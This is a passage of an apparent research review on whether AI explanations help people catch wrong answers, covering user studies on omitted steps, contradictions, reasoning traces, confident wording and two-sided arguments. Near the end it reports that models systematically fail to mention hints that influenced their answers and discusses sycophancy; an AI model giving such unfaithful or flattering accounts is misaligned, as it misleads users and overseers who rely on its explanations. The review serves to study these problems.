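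When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not open them. The links led to real pages with mostly accurate information, so people who clicked had a fair chance of finding the answer. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful from the start.

In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people questioned ChatGPT freely. The results suggest that talking with ChatGPT for longer does not replace checking its answers. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. They later repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. Their final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence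 rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

In the main experiment, two explanations besides the one about Brazil's population contradicted the wrong answers they were meant to support. One accompanied the answer that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The other described the platypus as the only mammal that does not bear live young, then mentioned echidnas as another exception. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

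The lower figure shows that contradictions helped, though with only three such questions, something else about them could explain part of the difference. It also shows a limit to Fok and Weld's argument. Each explanation contained everything needed to reject the answer, in fewer than 180 words and without specialist knowledge, yet about seven in ten people accepted the answer. Fok and Weld allow for this when they say that verification also depends on effort and willingness to think the problem through. People also have to notice that there is something to check, even when the explanation makes checking easy.

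Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for the reader. That might have helped in the skin and lungs example, where both numbers were on the screen, but it would help little when an explanation leaves out the step that would expose the mistake.

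## When the explanation leaves something out

A reader has to know what is missing to notice that an explanation leaves something out. Some researchers measure omissions by testing whether the model makes the same prediction from only the words the explanation highlights. Others test whether people notice what an explanation leaves out.

### Enough for the model

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a formula for highlighted text:

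sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here m(x) is the probability the model gives its predicted class when it reads the full text, and m(r) is the probability it gives that class when it reads only the highlighted words. Despite the name, a lower score is better, because a score near zero means the model is about as sure of its prediction with the highlights alone. A second measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in probability when the researchers delete the highlighted words, and a higher score is better.

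Suppose a classifier reads the complaint about the kitchen utensil from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study and labels it positive, with these invented probabilities:

| What the classifier reads | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The full review | 0.80 |
| Only "comfortably in my hand" | 0.78 |
| Only "handles" | 0.52 |
| The review without "comfortably in my hand" | 0.45 |

The phrase scores 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 for sufficiency, while "handles" scores 0.28. The phrase's comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. By both measures, the phrase explains the prediction well, even though it leaves out the "not" that made the review a complaint. Both measures compare the model's output on two versions of a text, without using the right answer or a human reader's judgment.

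A good score can also mean very little. A classifier that gave every text a probability of 0.80 would get a perfect score of zero no matter which words the explanation included. When DeYoung and colleagues tested a real model on fact-checking claims, the words with the highest attention weights scored 0.122, the same as random words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that developers could also manipulate the scores. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, its method raised LIME's combined score on the two measures from 0.16 to 1.00 without improving the model's answers.

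### Enough for a person

The words that are sufficient for a model's prediction can make no sense to a reader. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to a model's prediction, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and a question about what he had spent John Jacob Astor's money on. It answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the only word left of the question was "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which means that the single word is better than the whole question by this measure.

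The models gave the same answers to the full and shortened versions of the questions, but crowd workers did much worse on the shortened ones. On questions about a paragraph, their score fell from 81 out of 100 to 32. On questions about photographs, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%.

In another example, a paragraph said where two American football teams had practised for the Super Bowl, and the question asked about the Broncos. The model treated "Broncos" as the least important word. When the word was removed, a person could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because nothing had trained the models to give low confidence on incomplete questions. When the researchers added such training, the shortest version of a question that kept the model's answer the same grew from an average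 of 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy did not fall.

In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how much of a text people need to see to judge its sentiment. They took 100 film reviews that a model had classified correctly and showed crowd workers between 10% and 50% of the words, chosen either by the model or at random. With 10% of the words, workers guessed the sentiment correctly 61% of the time from the model's selection and 63% of the time from random words. Workers did better with the model's selection at greater lengths, and the gains began to level off at around 40% of the text. Most earlier studies of these reviews had highlighted only 10% to 30%.

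In both experiments, people could not see the deleted words. But highlights usually appear within the full text, where readers can check the surrounding words. An omission is more likely to mislead people when a display shows only extracts, or when they read only the highlighted words.

### What people think an explanation told them

An explanation can also be complete for its purpose and still lead people to conclusions it does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people in the United Kingdom about explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The model was either a logistic regression or a decision tree, both simple enough to explain exactly, so misunderstandings could not come from an unfaithful explanation.

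Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. For each type, they judged one statement about information the explanation gave and one about information it left out. They answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The right answer for left-out information was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it states | What it leaves unspecified | Right about stated information | Right about unspecified information |
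|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Decision surface | How one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary | How important those two measurements are | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would reverse the prediction | How important the changed measurements are | 53% | 39% |
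| Model architecture | The model's equation or tree | The combined effect of several measurements | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the study's regression coefficients. All three are below the 33% that people would have scored by guessing. Participants seem to have assumed that they could infer the answer from the explanation. They chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements on average, although it was the right answer for four.

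Xuan and colleagues conclude that people can easily over-interpret explanations that are easy to understand. People shown feature importance or decision surfaces scored highest on questions about information the explanation stated and lowest on questions about information it left out. But a reluctance to answer "cannot infer" would produce the same pattern. Someone who never chose that answer would do better on questions about stated information, where it was always wrong, and would get every question about unspecified information wrong. The clearer explanations may just have made people more willing to give a definite answer.

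With all four types of explanation, people who answered correctly about stated information were more confident than those who answered wrongly. For unspecified information, people who correctly answered "cannot infer" were less confident than those who wrongly answered "true" or "false", but this difference was statistically significant only for feature importance and model architecture.

Xuan and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence among people who did not know the explanation's limits. The answer options may partly explain it too, since "cannot infer" suits both a person who sees that the explanation does not cover the question and a person who has no idea. The second person gets credit for a right answer while reporting low confidence. The answer options are probably not the whole reason, because the least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more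 often than average (1.95 times, against 1.88).

Everyday knowledge may also have misled people. One statement about information the explanation didn't specify was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. Most people have heard that being overweight raises the risk, so the statement sounds true. But the feature importance chart showed only how much each measurement mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, and a model's predictions don't always match common sense. In the diabetes interface that Ngai and colleagues tested, the predicted risk sometimes rose as weight fell.

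### Errors in a chain of reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) removed steps from an AI's reasoning and compared the effect with that of other errors. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one photograph with a short description of an everyday situation. They then read an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, followed by its verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

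GPT-4 wrote the original reasoning, and the researchers checked every chain and replaced any that had flaws. Some chains led to the verdict that most people had given when the dataset was made, which counted as correct, and others led to the opposite verdict. To insert an error, the researchers used a language model to find a sentence on which the verdict depended, then changed the chain in one of three ways:

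- For an *omission*, they deleted the sentence and adjusted the text around it so that it still read smoothly.
- For a *contradiction*, they rewrote the sentence to deny its main claim, so that it conflicted with an earlier step.
- For an *invented fact*, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the photograph nor the description.

A language model then checked that each chain contained the intended error and no other kind.

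| Verdict | Error in the reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Correct | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Correct | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Correct | Invented fact | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Wrong | None | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Wrong | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
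| Wrong | Invented fact | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to detect and had the least effect on people's agreement and trust. Averaged over correct and wrong verdicts, an omission lowered agreement by about 0.2 points and trust by about 0.4, while the other two errors lowered agreement by 0.7 to 0.8 points and trust by 0.9 to 1.0. But when the verdict was correct, an omission lowered both agreement and trust by about 0.7 points. When the verdict was wrong, people already disagreed with it, and an omission made almost no difference to trust.

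People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong. Even when the reasoning contained no errors, 27% reported one if the verdict was wrong and 4% if it was correct. Some apparently treated a verdict they disagreed with as an error in the reasoning. After accounting for these false alarms, sensitivity to omissions (d′) is about 1.3 with a correct verdict and 0.6 with a wrong one. Park and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a verdict examine its reasoning less. The figures fit at least as well with the interpretation that people who disagree report errors more readily but are no better at recognising real ones. However, the 4% represents only about four people, so the d′ of 1.3 is uncertain.

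People who missed an error reported almost as much trust as people who saw flawless reasoning, with averages of 3.12 and 3.23. People who noticed an error averaged 1.99. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the person missed it and also gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the rate for contradictions and invented facts. An appendix to the paper gives different percentages for this combination, such as 42% for omissions with a correct verdict, but it is still much more common with omissions than with the other errors.

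### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also had GPT-4 reword each chain without changing its content. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral version words such as "likely", and the confident version words such as "definitely" and "obvious". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Average trust was 2.56 with the hedged wording and 2.70 with the other two.

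A confident tone therefore made people less likely to report an error, but it did not make them trust the system more. The percentages seem to include flawless chains, because the eight detection rates in the table also average 47%. If so, part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the effect was largest for omissions, so people probably missed more real errors too.

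### Filling the gap or overlooking it

People may miss omissions because they fill the gaps themselves. Someone who says it was wrong to park across a wheelchair ramp does not need to add that wheelchair users need the ramp. Park and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention, and accepted the reasoning without asking whether those steps were true. If a missing step was true and obvious, accepting the reasoning was sensible, and counting that as a missed error is too strict.

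Some of the results support this account. Participants noticed more than half of the contradictions and invented facts, so most of them must have read the reasoning. Half took at least 6.8 minutes to complete a study with only one scenario. The situations were also ordinary, and people could easily supply a missing step. Participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues spent about three minutes on each explanation and its questions, so rushing alone probably doesn't explain their unsupported conclusions.

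But people also missed 45% of the contradictions that accompanied a correct verdict, and a contradiction leaves no gap to fill. Park and colleagues report that their main results held when they excluded borderline omissions, presumably the ones readers could most easily have considered too obvious to mention. Filling gaps should also be easiest when the verdict seems right, so people should then be worst at telling incomplete from complete reasoning. The d′ figures show the opposite, but they are too uncertain to rule out gap-filling.

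Alternatively, people may not read the explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* analysed how long 283 people spent on an AI's suggestions about which university students would drop out. In one round, an explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer.

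The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. Taking longer did not guarantee better judgement. People who took less than two seconds over their final decision were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because the slower decisions involved harder cases. People also spent about four times as long on suggestions with a written explanation as on those without one. But when the AI gave a written explanation and disagreed with their first answer, participants with no experience of AI switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

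If people also skim moral reasoning when they agree with the verdict, this would explain why they reported fewer errors of every kind when the verdict was correct. It could also explain why omissions were the hardest to detect, since someone skimming may notice an odd statement but is unlikely to notice a missing one. The low trust ratings among people who detected errors and the effect of a confident tone are consistent with both accounts. Words such as "obvious" could discourage careful reading or persuade people that a missing step needs no defence. However, Park and colleagues asked participants directly about errors, which probably made them read more closely than people predicting which students would drop out.

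Omissions may also be hard to detect even for careful readers. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues gave the same chains to six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models detected 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions, a difference that boredom or haste is unlikely to explain.

The wording of the question strongly affected how many omissions an AI judge detected. When the researchers asked it only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, as they had asked the participants, it detected 31%. When they defined the three kinds of error for it, it detected 79%, with no more false alarms. Participants may have noticed a missing step and still answered "no", because many people would not call a gap a factual or logical error. No group of participants received the definitions, so people's low detection rates may partly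 reflect the wording of the question.

How often models omit necessary steps in ordinary use is uncertain. Omissions were the most common error that an AI judge reported in the six models' own reasoning. However, the judge reported errors in 23% of GPT-5.2's chains, only slightly more than the 20% it reported for chains that people had checked and found flawless.

An AI's explanation can contain every step a reader would expect and still leave out something that influenced the answer. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put hints into questions and checked whether models mentioned them in their step-by-step explanations. In more than 9,000 test cases, the models systematically underreported the hints.

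## Exam problems answered by a language model

In the study by Park and colleagues, readers could check the moral reasoning against everyday knowledge but still missed many flawed steps. University entrance exam problems are much harder to check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used such problems in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* to test whether a language model's explanations help people who cannot verify the answer themselves.

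They recruited high-school graduates online to judge a model's answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection based on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each right judgement on top of a fixed payment. About 25 people saw each of five displays:

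- *The answer alone.*
- *A reasoning trace*, the text the model wrote before it answered.
- *A summary* of the trace in under 250 words.
- *A one-sided explanation.* A model received the problem and the answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.
- *A two-sided explanation*, which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

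One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The model correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The two-sided explanation gave a short derivation in support of this answer. Its reasons against the answer were mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in a later step, which would lead to another of the listed options, but none of them identified an actual mistake. A reader who knows some calculus could notice this, but the two sides might look equally strong to anyone else.

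### The false trust rate

The false trust rate is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. When people saw reasoning traces, they accepted 75% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, half of them wrong, they therefore accepted 37.5 correct and 27 wrong answers, a false trust rate of 27 / 64.5, or 41.9%. When people saw only the answer, they accepted 30.2 correct and 27.1 wrong answers out of 100, a rate of 27.1 / 57.3, or 47.3%.

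| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate | Right judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

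The d′ values, calculated here from the first two columns, are low for every display. People did only slightly better than chance when shown only the answer, as expected for problems they mostly could not solve.

Palod and colleagues' own figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning traces create false trust and make people more likely to believe a wrong answer. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 percentage points, while acceptance of wrong answers was high, at 54%, with or without a trace. The false trust rate was lower with all four kinds of explanation than with the answer alone, and only one-sided explanations increased the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

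They also describe two-sided explanations as the only display that led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. But summaries and traces also did both, although traces reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. Unlike summaries and traces, two-sided explanations did not make people accept more answers overall. People accepted 57.3% of all answers with them, the same share as with the answer alone, but more of the accepted answers were correct. With traces, people accepted 64.5%.

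The false trust rate also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the rate with traces would have been about 15%. Comparisons of this rate between studies therefore mean little unless the models were wrong equally often.

The significance tests in the appendix compare each display with two-sided explanations. The conclusion about traces depends on comparing them with the answer alone, which none of the tests do. People who saw the answer alone had significantly lower odds of a right judgement than people who saw two-sided explanations (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032). The odds were almost the same for traces and two-sided explanations (odds ratio 1.01). One-sided explanations raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of 1.73 compared with two-sided ones (p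 = 0.017).

Even these significant results are fragile. In a simpler estimate in the appendix, two-sided explanations improved accuracy over the answer alone by 7.3 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 17.0, so the improvement could be zero. The regressions also include 15 comparisons, and with that many, a p-value of about 0.03 is weak evidence.

### Problems people knew and problems they did not

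Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows how often they then correctly judged whether the model's answer was right. The numbers in brackets are estimates of how many judgements each percentage represents. They are the whole numbers that fit both the published accuracy and false trust rates.

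| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| Summary | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

Showing the answer alone ranked first for people who knew the answer, two-sided explanations ranked first for those who might solve the problem, and traces ranked first for those who could not. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject can check an answer without help, while people who are less sure benefit from hearing both sides.

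The suggestion is reasonable, but the cells contain too few judgements to establish which display is best at each level. Only 11 judgements combined a trace with a known answer, and 7 were right. Two more right judgements would have put traces ahead of the answer alone. These 11 judgements may also have come from only a few people, since each person made eight. In the other two columns, the best display led the second best by about two judgements.

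Explanations of every kind seem to have helped a little when people did not know the answer, and this broad pattern is more secure than the finer ones. Across all problems whose answers people did not claim to know, they judged 47% of the model's answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 55% with summaries, 57% with one-sided explanations and 60% with either traces or two-sided explanations.

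People in the answer-alone group claimed to know the answer to about 18% of the problems, compared with 5.5% in the trace group. A few confident individuals could account for this difference. But participants rated each problem just before seeing the model's answer to it, so the explanations they had read for earlier problems may also have affected how much they claimed to know. The answer-alone group was the least accurate, even though it would have had an advantage if its members really did know more. If all five groups had contained the same mix of familiarity, the trace group would have led the answer-alone group by about 10 points instead of 7.

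Familiarity mattered more than the choice of display. Across the five groups, people judged about 75% of the answers correctly when they said they knew the solution, 57% when they thought they might solve the problem with more time, and 55% when they thought they could not. In the answer-alone group, people who said they knew the solution seem to have accepted all 17 of the correct answers they saw, but also 7 of the 18 wrong ones.

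### Helpfulness ratings and accuracy

After judging each answer, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| Display | Rated helpful | Answers accepted when helpful | Right judgements when helpful | Right judgements when not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 86.7% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 77.3% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
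| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 69.3% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 59.7% | 64.0% | 50.9% |

People rated traces the least helpful, although the trace was the only display that contained what the model had written while working out the answer. They rated one-sided explanations the most helpful, even though a model wrote these afterwards from the problem and the answer alone. The ratings seem to measure how clear a text is, and they are weak evidence of whether it describes how the model reached the answer.

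When people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of the correct answers and 22% of the wrong ones, so they told the two apart much better. Palod and colleagues argue that the more convincing a trace is, the worse people become at noticing mistakes. But participants rated helpfulness after judging whether the answer was correct, and someone who has just accepted an answer may well call its reasoning helpful. The ratings in Ford and Keane's study had the same problem. A confusing trace may also have been a useful warning, since about 56% of the traces that people found unhelpful led to wrong answers, compared with 45% of the helpful ones.

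Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar gap between preference and performance in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. Their 50 participants looked for errors in GPT-5 solutions presented in six formats. The most popular format, preferred by 26%, stated a plan and then carried it out. Plain step-by-step reasoning tied for second with 22%. Participants located 95.5% of the errors the researchers had inserted when they read step-by-step reasoning, compared with 57.1% when they read the plan format. They also wrongly reported errors in fewer of the correct solutions, 7.7% with step-by-step reasoning and 19.2% with the plan format.

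Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that help them less, but the evidence on false alarms is weak because those two percentages probably represent two and five judgements. Participants were also partly right about what helped them, since they rated plain reasoning the easiest to understand, and more of them chose it than any other format as the best for detecting errors.

### The cost of hearing both sides

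An earlier experiment suggests that two-sided explanations help mainly when the model is often wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some saw a one-sided explanation from a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. Others saw arguments for and against the claim side by side, without a verdict from the model.

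When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who saw it were right 35% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw both arguments. When the explanation was correct, they were right 87% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw both arguments. At these rates, showing both arguments improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims, so showing both arguments lowered overall accuracy from 74% to about 69%.

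Palod and colleagues used a model that was wrong half the time, which favours two-sided explanations. If the model had been right on 80% of the problems, and people had responded to each answer as they did in the experiment, people would have judged 69% of the answers correctly with traces, 68% with one-sided explanations and 65% with two-sided ones. People might accept more answers if they noticed that a model was usually right, but they would not necessarily get better at spotting its remaining mistakes.

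In about 42% of the written comments that Si and colleagues collected, participants said they picked whichever of the two arguments seemed more convincing. This fails when a model argues convincingly for a false claim. For example, one claim put the baseball manager Joe Torre third on the all-time list of wins, when he was fifth. ChatGPT's supporting argument only repeated that he ranked third, and some participants believed it. In another 27% of the comments, both arguments supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other side. That agreement was a much better clue to the correct answer.

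Real knowledge can help people reject wrong explanations, but some participants also rejected correct ones because of what they thought they knew. One had toured the former prison on Alcatraz and remembered a false claim about its music room as true. Personal knowledge or guessing accounted for 46% of the comments from cases where people judged a claim wrongly despite a correct one-sided explanation.

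In all conditions, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether their judgements were right. Average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the judgement was wrong, except among people who had no help. People were less confident with either kind of explanation than with passages from Wikipedia, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

### Questions that contain what a reader needs

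One-sided explanations can also help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each person got ten questions, six of which GPT-5 had answered correctly. Error recovery in the table is the share of GPT-5's mistakes for which the person chose the correct answer.

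| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the model's explanations, people accepted more correct answers, corrected more mistakes, and were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. Only 20 people saw each display, but the difference in accuracy is large. The evidence on error correction is less clear because the paper reports the same test statistic for both measures, and at least one may be a copying error.

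An LSAT logic question states everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. This is close to what Fok and Weld mean by verifiability. A physics problem requires knowledge it does not supply, and the explanation can only assert the relevant law. This could be why explanations helped people much more with LSAT logic questions than with engineering entrance problems.

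Cohen and colleagues found that explanations did not improve people's accuracy on visual puzzles, where they had to infer a missing panel from a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, but did not improve further when they saw the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

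The kind of task may not fully explain the contrast. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and better explanations might have helped more. Greater confidence is also sometimes justified. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations made people both more confident and more accurate when they predicted how a model would answer an altered question.

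### Fitting the explanation to a person's trust

If one-sided explanations encourage acceptance and arguments against an answer encourage doubt, a system could offer whichever a person needs. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople who answered school science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

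People's trust after one case predicted what they did in the next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across trust levels, the correlation between trust and how often people switched to the AI's answer was 0.80 to 0.95. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between trust and agreement, but they compared individuals, while Srinivasan and Thomason averaged over everyone who reported the same trust level. Averaging this way removes most of the variation between people and makes a correlation look much stronger.

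In the main experiments, the AI gave reasons for its answer when a person's trust was below 5 and reasons against it when trust was above 8. GPT-4o had written both kinds in advance. With a simulated AI, reasons for the answer reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and reasons against it reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Final decisions improved in both situations. The reasons were less useful when people saw them in every case, and always showing the doctors reasons for the answer made them less accurate.

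A further test used a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. It generated ten lines of reasoning for each science question and gave the most common conclusion as its answer. When people's trust was low, they also saw a line of reasoning that supported this answer. When it was high, they saw one that led to the other option, if the model had generated one. In cases where trust was low or high and the person had first disagreed with the model, accuracy was 67.8% with this method and 58.4% without it. With 30 people in each group, underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

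Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate experiment on the science questions, a 10-second pause without an explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The researchers would have needed a group that waited equally long without an explanation to measure what the reasons contributed.

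An explanation can change a person's trust, and therefore whether their next case counts as a low-trust case. After the first few cases, the low-trust cases in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people, which would make the comparison between groups less reliable. People whose trust stayed low also contributed more of these cases than others did.

The method is hard to use outside an experiment, because few people would rate their trust after every answer, and they often never learn whether an answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each person's answers and the AI's successes. Their best estimate correlated at 0.51 with the reported ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. High trust is also sometimes justified, and Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that giving someone reasons to doubt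 an AI could do harm when the AI is much more accurate than that person.

### Explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a broader change in a July 2026 position paper, which draws on existing studies, including the one by Palod and colleagues. They want researchers to judge models' explanations of their own answers by actionability, meaning how well the explanations help people make informed decisions and act on them. A medical model, for instance, could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. They suggest testing such designs by measuring people's decisions with and without the explanations, as the experiments on exam problems did.

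The proposal addresses a real weakness of plausible explanations, which is that they can make a wrong answer sound right. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly blame sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter the user. Requiring a model to argue against its own answer at least leaves less room for sycophancy. But Si and colleagues found that a model can also argue persuasively for the wrong side, and that having to choose between two arguments leads people to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise get right.

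Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with treating explanations as arguments. The two-sided explanations of exam problems were written by a model that had been given the finished answer, so they did not show how the first model reached it. People still judged the answers about as well with them as with the original reasoning. An argument can help someone test an answer even if it played no part in producing it, as long as the person knows enough to tell a real objection from a hypothetical one. Faithfulness matters more when the question is about the model itself, such as whether it relied on a patient's symptoms or on an accidental pattern in the hospital's records.
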